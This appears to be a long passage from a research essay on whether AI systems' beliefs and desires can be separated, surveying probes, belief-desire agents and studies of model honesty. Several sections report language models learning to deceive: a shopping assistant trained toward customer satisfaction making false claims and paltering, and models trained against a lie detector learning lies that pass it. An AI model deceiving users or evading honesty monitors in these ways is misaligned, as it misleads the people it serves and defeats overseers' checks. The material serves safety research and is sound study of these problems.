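Suppose a delivery driver can take a bridge that is open half the time. The trip earns 10 if the bridge is open and 2 if it is closed, so it earns 6 on average. A truthful model sets q to 0.5 for each outcome, which makes the right-hand side the logarithm of about 4.5. The right-hand side reaches its maximum, the logarithm of 6, when the model weights each outcome by its true probability times its return. Those weights are 5 for open and 1 for closed, so the best model under this objective puts the probability that the bridge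 is open at 5/6, or about 83%.

The driver still chooses well. The bound now equals the logarithm of the true average, so she would choose the bridge over a road that always earns 5, and would choose a road that always earns 7 over the bridge. Her behaviour gives no sign that her belief is wrong. Developers could use a probe that reads the 83% perfectly and still be misled about the bridge, because the belief itself is wrong. This failure differs from the one Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe, since nobody has trained on a detector.

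### New desires change what the agent will do

Keeping the two parts separate should also make it possible to change a system's desires without retraining its beliefs. Successor features, a technique that André Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017 to help agents transfer what they learn between tasks, come close to doing this. The agent learns how much of each kind of outcome to expect if it follows a given policy, and a separate list of weights gives the value of each kind:

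$$V^{\pi}(s) = \psi^{\pi}(s) \cdot w$$

Here ψ is the expected total of each outcome from state s onwards, usually with later outcomes counting for less, and w is the list of weights. This is a weighted sum, like Byrnes's model of valence.

A courier robot's usual fast route might lead to 2 deliveries and 1 near miss with a pedestrian. If a delivery is worth 1 and a near miss −1, the route is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The developers then decide they care more about pedestrians and change the value of a near miss to −3, so the route is now worth 2 − 3 = −1. The robot's expectations about deliveries and near misses have not changed, and the developers did not have to retrain anything.

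The catch is the π in the formula. The robot's expectations describe what happens if it keeps following its old policy, and the purpose of changing the weights was to make it stop. Once it drives differently, it will make fewer deliveries and have fewer near misses, and the figures 2 and 1 will be wrong. It then has to learn new ones. The robot can avoid some of this work if it has stored expectations for several policies and picks whichever scores best under the new weights:

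| Stored policy | Deliveries | Near misses | Value with weights (1, −1) | Value with weights (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Careful route | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The robot switches to the careful route as soon as the weights change. But it can choose only among policies it has already learned about, and the best one for the new weights may not be among them.

This limits how complete any separation can be. If a system has beliefs about its own future, some of them must change when its desires change, or they will be false. A belief such as "braking at this speed takes 12 metres" can stay the same, because it is about the result of an action and not about which action the robot will take. Dreamer's world model mostly holds beliefs of this kind, while its critic must relearn its estimates, which depend on the actor's current behaviour, when the reward changes.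 A developer testing for separation should therefore expect the system's predictions about itself to change when its goals change, but should worry if its predictions about braking distances also change.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Another option is to leave desires out altogether. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty explicitly. The system would be designed to explain the world rather than act in it or please people, and it would have no persistent goals.

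But people generally want answers so that they can act on them. If a company repeatedly asks a predictor which action would bring in the most money and then does whatever it answers, the company and the predictor together act like an agent that wants money. On the action-based view of desire, the combination seems to count as having that desire.

Bengio and colleagues' reply is largely about how people should use the system. They want it to help human scientists and to serve as a guardrail for AI agents that do have goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and a rule outside the predictor would block the action if that probability was too high. The rule contains the preference about how much risk to accept, so the predictor can learn from evidence alone.

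This reply seems reasonable as far as the design goes, but it depends on what developers do later. Suppose the guardrail blocks many profitable actions. Developers could raise the permitted probability of harm, which would change only the rule. But if they retrained the predictor until the guardrail blocked fewer actions, the company's wishes would influence the predictor's estimates of harm, much as the scolded cook came to undercount his stock.

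### Slots for belief and desire

The oldest engineering tradition of this kind is the belief-desire-intention agent, which takes its vocabulary from philosophy and is based on Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s. These agents keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Intentions are the desires an agent has committed to pursuing. One function reconciles new observations with existing beliefs. Another proposes desires based on those beliefs and the agent's current intentions, and a filter then selects which desires to pursue. In the classic systems, programmers wrote most of this by hand, so they could read each part directly.

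Researchers have applied machine learning to some parts of these agents more than others. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, reviewed 98 papers that add machine learning to agents that fit this scheme at least loosely. Of these, 81 dealt with planning, representing beliefs, or both. They call desires "vastly underexplored". They count six papers on representing desires with machine learning in their text but list 15 in their table. They found none in which a learned component proposes the desires. Even 15 is too high a count of studies of separate desire modules, because in several of those papers a single language model represents the desires implicitly, along with much else.

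BDIBottleneck, a system presented in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), has one learned slot for beliefs and another for goals. Its task is to predict where simulated pedestrians are going, out of 24 places in six categories such as food and study. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a set of beliefs about which places are open. All the places are open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that three to five are closed, and they never choose those places.

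BDIBottleneck uses ten of a pedestrian's past walks to estimate her preferences. It compares these with five recent walks to estimate which places she believes are open, because someone who has stopped visiting a favourite café may think it has shut. The part of the network that predicts her destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of her current walk, so a researcher can edit either estimate and see how the prediction changes. The simulator supplied the correct beliefs and preferences during training.

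When Doering and colleagues removed the desire slot, predictions became much worse, but removing the belief slot kept accuracy within one percentage point of the full system's. They attribute this small effect to false beliefs being rare in the simulation and affecting few destinations. They say the belief slot is there so researchers can ask what a pedestrian would do if she believed something else.

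Editing the belief slot had a weak effect. Halfway through a walk, the researchers changed the slot to represent the pedestrian believing that her actual destination was closed. The probability that BDIBottleneck gave to that destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. After the researchers accounted for repeated walks by the same pedestrian, the result was borderline for familiar pedestrians and held up for new ones. A simulated pedestrian who held that belief would have ruled the destination out entirely. Editing the desire slot had a far larger effect. Inserting a preference for a single category raised that category's probability by an average of 34 percentage points for familiar pedestrians.

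The belief slot also got worse during training at identifying the places a pedestrian wrongly believed were closed. Its F1 score, which is high only if the slot finds most of these places and raises few false alarms, peaked at 40.4% early on and had fallen to 33.3% in the version Doering and colleagues kept. They think the slot lost some sensitivity to false beliefs as training concentrated on predicting destinations. If so, this is a small case of the problem that Dreamer's frozen world model avoids. The slots are separate representations, but the loss for predicting destinations can still change the weights that fill the belief slot.

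When Doering and colleagues made false beliefs more common in the simulation, the F1 score on test walks rose from about 39% to 52%, so the weakness came at least partly from too few examples of false beliefs.

BDIBottleneck describes the minds of other agents and has no goals of its own, so it can't show that an agent's own beliefs would survive training on reward. It also depended on a simulator that supplied labels for every pedestrian's beliefs. Doering and colleagues note that records of real behaviour contain no such labels, and suggest looking for indirect signs, such as people changing their route only after a closure is announced.

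## Whether a language model's beliefs and goals can be told apart

Researchers have to infer a language model's beliefs and goals from its behavior or its internal activity because, unlike BDIBottleneck, the model has no separate slots for them, and no simulator can supply the correct labels.

### What choices leave open

Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work. He may think the chance of rain is 0.2, and count having the umbrella as a gain of 10 if it rains and a loss of 1 if it stays dry. His expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and his expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so he takes it. Or he may think the chance of rain is 0.5, and count the gain as 4 and the loss as 1.6. His expected gain is then 0.5 × 4 = 2 and his expected loss is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, as before. Any chance of rain p between 0 and 1 gives the same two expected figures if the gain when it rains is 2/p and the loss when it stays dry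 is 0.8/(1 − p).

Watching more of the man's choices may not show which description is right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains a standard way to find out which of two things a person considers more likely, which is to offer a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A man who puts the chance of rain at 0.2 should choose the dollar for dry weather, while a man who puts it at 0.5 shouldn't care which he gets. This test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him in any weather. The second description of the man multiplies the value of everything that happens in the rain by 0.4, and of everything that happens on a dry day by 1.6. If it does the same to money, the dollar for rain is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to him and the dollar for dry weather is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. He would then make the same choice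 as a man who puts rain at 0.2 and values every dollar at 1, because the two bets are worth the same amounts to both.

Watching him learn doesn't help us tell the two descriptions apart either. Suppose he hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, the probability he assigns to rain rises from 0.2 to 3/7 under the first description and from 0.5 to 3/4 under the second. Under both, his expected gain from the umbrella is now 7.5 times his expected loss.

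An observer can choose between the descriptions only by assuming something about what the man wants, for example that he values money equally in any weather. This is usually a fair assumption about people. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model its winnings, and it isn't clear that the model would care about the money. If developers can't choose between the descriptions, they don't know whether to correct the model's beliefs or its goals.

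### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the inference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes, including any that come from false beliefs.

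The proofs assume an observer who already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, and so would learn nothing from watching further. Every possible reward function is still compatible with the policy. One strange planner is enough to prove this, because it produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

The paper's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually exclude contrived ones, does not rule out such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts as he does regardless. In the second, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, for its own sake. In the third, he hates everything he does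 and always picks the worst option. Each explanation needs only the policy and a few lines of code, and no explanation can be much shorter because all of them must contain enough information to reproduce the policy.

We also can't distinguish a desire from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. If we reverse the reward function in any explanation and have the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. For example, the explanation that a man wants to stay dry is hardly simpler than the explanation that he wants to get wet and reliably fails.

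The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could express any chosen explanation in a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the explanations people would accept as sensible are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to include much detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's wants and biases would have to specify the size of every such effect.

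Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. The paper concludes that they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. It calls them normative assumptions. Developers could build similar assumptions into a system that interprets human behaviour, but it is less clear what to assume about a language model, which has no bodily needs such as eating or staying dry.

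### Two unknowns instead of one

The problem affects anyone trying to build a lie detector for AI, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. They can't label the examples without knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

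Smith and colleagues think of beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets you predict the third. An animal's desires are usually clear, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. So when a dog creeps towards the dinner table, its owner can infer that it believes there is food there and that nobody is watching.

Nobody can make a comparable assumption about a language model. The paper likens the claim that a model wants to reduce its training loss to the claim that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness. Genetic fitness describes the process that shaped animals, and we don't expect them to think about it. Researchers are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its desires, and have only its actions as evidence.

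A model's beliefs also depend on its context far more than an animal's do. In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original prompt changed its belief about its identity. If they are right, it would be a mistake to label its answers as lies because Gemini normally knows what it is.

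Prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, seem to work differently. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice and assured the president that everything was secure. When the researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but one judged most groups of them much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Gemini almost always stopped role-playing when told to. MASK would count its reply to the president as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

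Conversation also leaves out one of the best kinds of evidence about belief, which is how someone acts. If a woman says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, her refusal suggests that she thinks otherwise. A chat model only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents that can run programs and change files may provide clearer cases.

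They think everyday talk about what models believe can be useful. A programmer may notice that Gemini "thinks" she is using one package manager when she is using another, correct her prompt and get better code. But she can take Gemini's goal for granted because she has just told it what to write. Someone investigating deception can't assume she knows the model's goal, because that is part of what she is trying to find out.

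### Looking inside the model

The two descriptions of the man with the umbrella match everything he does but differ in what he believes and wants. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. David Lewis replied a year later with a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger, whom he called Karl. Lewis admitted that nobody knows this much about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers nearly have such knowledge of a neural network, because they can inspect its weights and activations and run it again under different conditions.

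His project of propositional interpretability would use this access to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Ideally, it would produce a "thought log" in which each entry gives both the attitude and its content. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move would win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move.

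To write such a log, researchers need a way to decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophical theories. The first is that a state represents rain if it carries information about rain, for instance by usually occurring when it rains. The second is that a state represents rain if the system uses it that way, for instance if the state leads it to look for shelter. Probes mostly provide evidence that a state carries information, while editing the state and watching the output provides evidence of how the system uses it. In the Othello network described earlier, researchers changed activations that encoded a black disc so that they encoded a white one, and the network then chose moves that suited the altered board.

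This suggests a way to tell the two descriptions of the man apart. A state that represents the chance of rain should change when the forecast changes and stay the same when the umbrella gets heavier. A state that represents the nuisance of carrying an umbrella should do the reverse. Large enough edits to either state should change his choice. If a network had both states, a researcher could try to read whether the first represented a chance of 0.2 or 0.5, though she would first have to work out its scale. The proofs about simplicity don't rule this out, because they concern what an observer can infer from a policy alone, and she would also have evidence about how the network computes that policy.

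But the network may not contain two such states. To decide about the umbrella, it only has to compute that 2 is more than 0.8. If its training always involved the same umbrella, it could learn to link dark clouds directly to taking the umbrella, without representing the chance of rain and the nuisance separately. Smith and colleagues give a similar example from chess. A program that searches possible moves may often play discovered attacks, and its opponents may learn to expect them, even if nothing inside the program represents a discovered attack. If a network has no separate states for the chance and the nuisance, looking inside won't show which description is right.

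Varied training should make separate states for beliefs and goals more useful. A network trained on many combinations of forecasts and umbrellas would do better if it could assess the forecast and the umbrella separately and then combine the results. Language models train on very varied text, which is a reason to look for separate states in them but does not show that they exist.

### What a reading of belief has to pass

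Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation in a language model is enough like a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

A representation is accurate if it is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can check this with settled facts, but a probe can score well for the wrong reason. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original statements.

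Other properties of a statement could mislead a probe in the same way, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. For separating beliefs from desires, another such property matters: whether training rewarded the model for saying the statement. On settled facts, the true answer is usually also the rewarded one, so a probe could score well by detecting what the model is inclined to assert. Researchers would need cases where truth and reward differ to tell which one the probe detects.

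Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A high reading for a statement should go with a low reading for its negation, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its reading. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Burns and colleagues relied mainly on a version of this standard when they built a belief probe in 2022. But what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so the standard doesn't single out the model's own beliefs. A desire could also pass part of the test, since a system that wants rain doesn't want dry weather. However, strengths of desire don't combine the way probabilities do.

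A representation is uniform if researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. Uniformity would make a probe useful because researchers could apply it to questions whose answers they don't know. The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence and think better tools might find a more uniform representation.

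The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In the paper's example, a model is told that it is raining, that "you don't want to get wet" and that the available items are an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It should recommend the umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

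True beliefs are as useful to a model that is trying to deceive people as to one that is trying to inform them, but the two models will give very different answers. Researchers therefore can't say how editing a belief should change a model's output unless they know something about its goals. The umbrella question avoids this problem by stating the goal in the prompt. That works for simple tasks, but a model might also have goals that aren't in the prompt, and developers most need to know about those.

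None of these standards tests for desires. Chalmers notes a similar gap in causal tracing, which finds the activations a model needs to state a particular fact. Its users present it as a way to locate beliefs or knowledge, but it doesn't yet cover goals. He suggests they might extend it to goals with sentences such as "My goal is that ...". This would show where a statement about goals comes from, but a deceptive model could make the statement without having the goal. He expects the whole programme to take decades.

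### One slot for what Anna thinks and what is true

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave language models short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could usually complete a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue" and a sentence about the facts with "red". The researchers wanted to know where in the network the difference lay.

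The method copies part of the model's activations from one run into another. Suppose the model reads in one run that Anna believes the cup is blue, and in a second run that she believes it is red. An automated search looks for a small set of directions in the activations whose values, when copied from the second run into the first, change the answer from blue to red. The researchers then test these directions on new stories. They can also test whether directions found with one kind of question work for another.

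They found that a single slot held the colour for both kinds of question. In the main tests on three models, directions that the search had chosen for changing one kind of answer, about Anna's belief or about reality, also changed the other kind with 87% to 95% of their full effect. The slot recorded which colour to give but not whether that colour was Anna's belief or the truth.

The model selected between belief and reality elsewhere, at the last word of the question. Steele and colleagues ran the model on a story about another character's belief, with a different object and a third colour. They copied a component of the activations at that word into a run that would otherwise have answered with the cup's true colour. The model then answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never with the colour from the other story, so the component had changed which colour the model looked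 up but did not itself contain a colour. They call this component a router. They found another router for reality, and neither worked well in place of the other.

They also checked that the models use these routers in ordinary operation. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, an open model, reduced its accuracy about the character's belief from 95.6% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced its accuracy about the facts from 100% to 2.2%. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

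In a control experiment on a version of Qwen, an ordinary probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished words from the clause about belief from words from the clause about reality. But the slot that controlled the answers worked the same way for both, and the network selected between them later. A researcher who had only the probe might have wrongly concluded that the network kept belief and reality apart at the colour word.

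The study gives mixed evidence on separation in representation, because it found separate routers but a shared slot. It did not test for separation in parameters or in updating. The stories follow a few simple templates and the models have 7 or 14 billion parameters, so larger models and more natural text might give different results. The study also compares belief with reality, not with desire, and Anna's belief is not the model's own. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet the standards for belief.

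Still, their result suggests how a probe could fail. If a model stored the content of its own beliefs and desires in one slot and recorded elsewhere which were beliefs and which were desires, a probe trained on that slot would detect the content but not whether the model believed it or desired it. A stop-gradient that protected the slot would then protect the content of both. We don't yet know whether models represent their own attitudes this way.

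### An agent that walks into walls

With agents, researchers can at least compare actions with beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a small maze drawn as text. The model has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole maze, writes out its reasoning and tries to move one square. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The set-up comes from an evaluation of goal-directedness that Arghal and colleagues published earlier in 2026. Okcu, Wang and colleagues also cite that evaluation among studies showing that a model's activations can encode its surroundings.

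The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by training probes to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's activations. They estimated its desires with inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state of the maze a score, calculated from the model's activations in that state, and adjusted the calculation until the high scores went to the states the model tended to move into. They treated each score as the value the model places on being in that state.

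They then asked how good each move was according to the estimated belief and values. The same calculation works for the umbrella. A man who puts the chance of rain at 0.2, with a gain of 10 if it rains and a cost of 1 if it doesn't, expects 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 from taking his umbrella and 0 from leaving it. If he leaves it, his belief-action gap is the 1.2 he gives up by his own standards. If he had known the weather in advance, he could have taken the umbrella only when it was going to rain and expected 0.2 × 10 = 2. The extra 0.8 is the value of the information he lacked, and adding it to the gap gives his expected regret of 2. A man who leaves his umbrella but puts the chance of rain at 0.5, with a gain of 4 and a cost of 1.6, has the same gap and the same regret, so the calculation can't distinguish the two men without a separate measurement of belief.

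Okcu and colleagues made the calculation before and after the model reasoned, with these average results:

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

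Reasoning made the moves more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values, even though the probes became worse at reading the beliefs. In new states, which the researchers kept out of the probes' training, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The researchers conclude that the greater consistency did not simply come from a more precise picture of the maze.

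When a probe spreads its probability over many squares, the expected values of the four moves tend to become more alike, so almost any move looks nearly as good as the best one. This may explain some of the fall in the gap. A worse probe reading also doesn't prove that the model lost track of its position, since the information may have remained in activations that the probe didn't cover.

The estimates of desire are weaker still. They correctly predicted 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. They also depend on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that the model is more likely to make moves it values more. If a move seems to go against the model's desires, the estimate of those desires may be wrong.

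Asking the model about the maze gives evidence that doesn't depend on the estimated values. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. They looked at 682 occasions when its preferred move changed, and any of its six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong on only 14 of them. Its preference went from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of these cases.

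Mistakes about those six facts therefore can't explain all the bad moves. But the model answered the questions in separate runs, so a correct answer shows only that it could work out the fact. It may not have taken the fact into account when it chose its move.

The model's written reasoning had a much stronger effect on its choices. The researchers sometimes added a sentence saying that the model's second choice of move was correct. When the model's probability for the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, the added sentence always changed its preference to the suggested move. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence still did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

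Editing activations was much less effective. The researchers chose a place where they could predict how settled the model was on a move, and added a direction associated with the move they wanted. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 words or word-pieces of reasoning redirected the model in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers caution that other edits might work better.

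This study also concerns separation in representation but offers direct evidence only about beliefs, because the researchers estimated desires from choices. It also suggests that reading an agent's beliefs and desires may not be enough to predict its actions, because the process that turns them into an action can fail by itself. An agent may represent the wall correctly, want to reach the goal and still walk into the wall.

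In both experiments, the language models' weights stayed fixed, so the results can't show whether beliefs and desires are separate in updating.

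## Whether training changes what a model believes or only what it says

To find out whether beliefs and desires update separately, researchers have to train a model and measure its beliefs before and after. They have tried rewarding answers that please people, rewarding answers that pass a lie detector, and teaching the model a new fact directly. In each case the model may learn to say something different without believing it, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers measure belief.

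### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that runs on a language model. In 1,200 scenarios, the assistant could see some or all of the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices. Each scenario had three versions, one where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, one where it lacked the feature, and one where the assistant had no information either way.

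The study compared Llama-3-8b, one of Meta's models, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for satisfying customers. Before this training, the model claimed that a product had a feature in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it and 20.9% of cases where the model had no information about it. After training, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

The researchers also wanted to know what the model believed when it made these claims. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to the answer as its belief. They then compared beliefs with claims using a "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth:

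$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs. It would also be near 0 if the model always claimed the opposite of what it believed, so the researchers check whether r is positive or negative.

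In an invented example, an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four products having some feature, and claims that only the first two have it. The correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.99, and the index is 0.01. If training leads the assistant to claim that the third product also has the feature, the correlation drops to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. But if training also raises the probability it assigns to the third product from 0.2 to 0.7, the index is only 0.03, because the new claim matches the new belief. The index can therefore help to distinguish a model that has become less honest from one that has come to believe its false claims.

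In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285, and the model's claims increased most for statements it gave a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth and had much less effect on its knowledge of what was true.

If they are right, preference training can change a model's desires and leave its beliefs mostly intact, even when nothing protects the beliefs. But the beliefs were easy to preserve in this experiment because the facts were in the prompt, where the model could reread them. Training might more easily damage knowledge stored in the weights. The experiment also measured beliefs through the model's outputs, using its answers to multiple-choice questions. Training rewarded the way the model talked to customers, and may not have affected how it answers those questions. The index would also rise if training had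 made the measured beliefs noisier.

Training also made each instance of paltering, or using true statements to mislead, nearly twice as harmful by the researchers' measure of how good people's decisions were. An example of paltering is praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. A detector that looks for false statements could miss this kind of answer.

### Putting a lie detector into preference training

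If preference training makes models less honest, an obvious remedy is to help the people who judge the answers notice lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful response and one that contradicts the information in the prompt. In one conversation, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

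The detector was a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. The researchers used it to simulate judges who favor a lie over the truth unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The judges chose between each pair of responses at random, with odds that depended on the points, so they picked an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

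Cundy and Gleave trained models on these judgements in two ways. In GRPO, a policy gradient method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the judgements scores them. In DPO, the model learns directly from the dataset's pairs of responses and writes none of its own during training.

A model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its responses when the detector caught 95% of the dataset's lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic detection rates.

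The points show that the GRPO model learned more than a preference for lying. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below a third. At a detection rate of 57%, an average lie earns 0.29 points. A model that told lies like those in the dataset would have scored higher by being honest, so this model must have learned to tell lies the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave confirm that models trained with GRPO passed the detector used in their training with very high probability.

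This resembles the failure in Byrnes's February 2026 note, where reward reinforces a deceptive plan that the probe happens to miss. A DPO model gets no feedback on its own attempts during training, which probably explains why it lied less.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a weak penalty and the same detector, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. Reward models that predicted the points more accurately generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The researchers recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty, and a monitor that plays no part in the labelling.

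The detector always read the original model's activations as that model processed a response, so changes to the trained model's own activations could not affect the score. The trained model could lower its score only by writing something different. The study therefore doesn't show that the deceptive models hid their beliefs from the detector. Whether the trained model's own representation of lying also changed is a separate question. Many of the evasive responses still scored well above honest ones, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

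### Reading a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), they chose to read a frozen model to make evasion harder.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, used web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or unsupported. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. During training, when a probe flags a claim, the model has to keep it, retract it or correct it. A frozen copy of the original Gemma then processes the model's response, and other probes use the copy's activations to estimate whether the response deals with the mistake. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, and reinforcement learning updates only the model in training.

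In the sales agent example described earlier, when the gradient passed through the detector, training lowered the belief weight u from its starting value of 0.8, and the detector's reading fell with it. If the developers instead read the belief from a frozen copy in which u stays at 0.8, the same evidence always gives the same reading, because training the agent can't alter the representation that the detector reads. However, the agent's own u can still change, so the copy doesn't protect the beliefs of the model in training.

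The copy also processes only what the trained model writes, so its activations may show that the original Gemma represents a claim as false, but not what the trained model believes. If the trained model later learned facts that the copy lacked, the copy might mark true statements as false.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from the effect that corrections inserted during writing had on everything the model wrote afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not improved by becoming vague.

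Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 candidate responses, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's, and the choices were about equally successful. This suggests training had not changed the relevant representation enough to spoil the ranking, though they tested only one random seed and trained for only 360 steps.

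Much of the information the model needed seems to have been in its activations already. On validation data, the probe for false claims would rank a supported claim and an unsupported one correctly 94% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers asked the original Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. Choosing among 256 candidates by these grades gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points lower than choosing with the probes. Training could therefore improve what the model said by drawing on information it already had, without giving it new beliefs.

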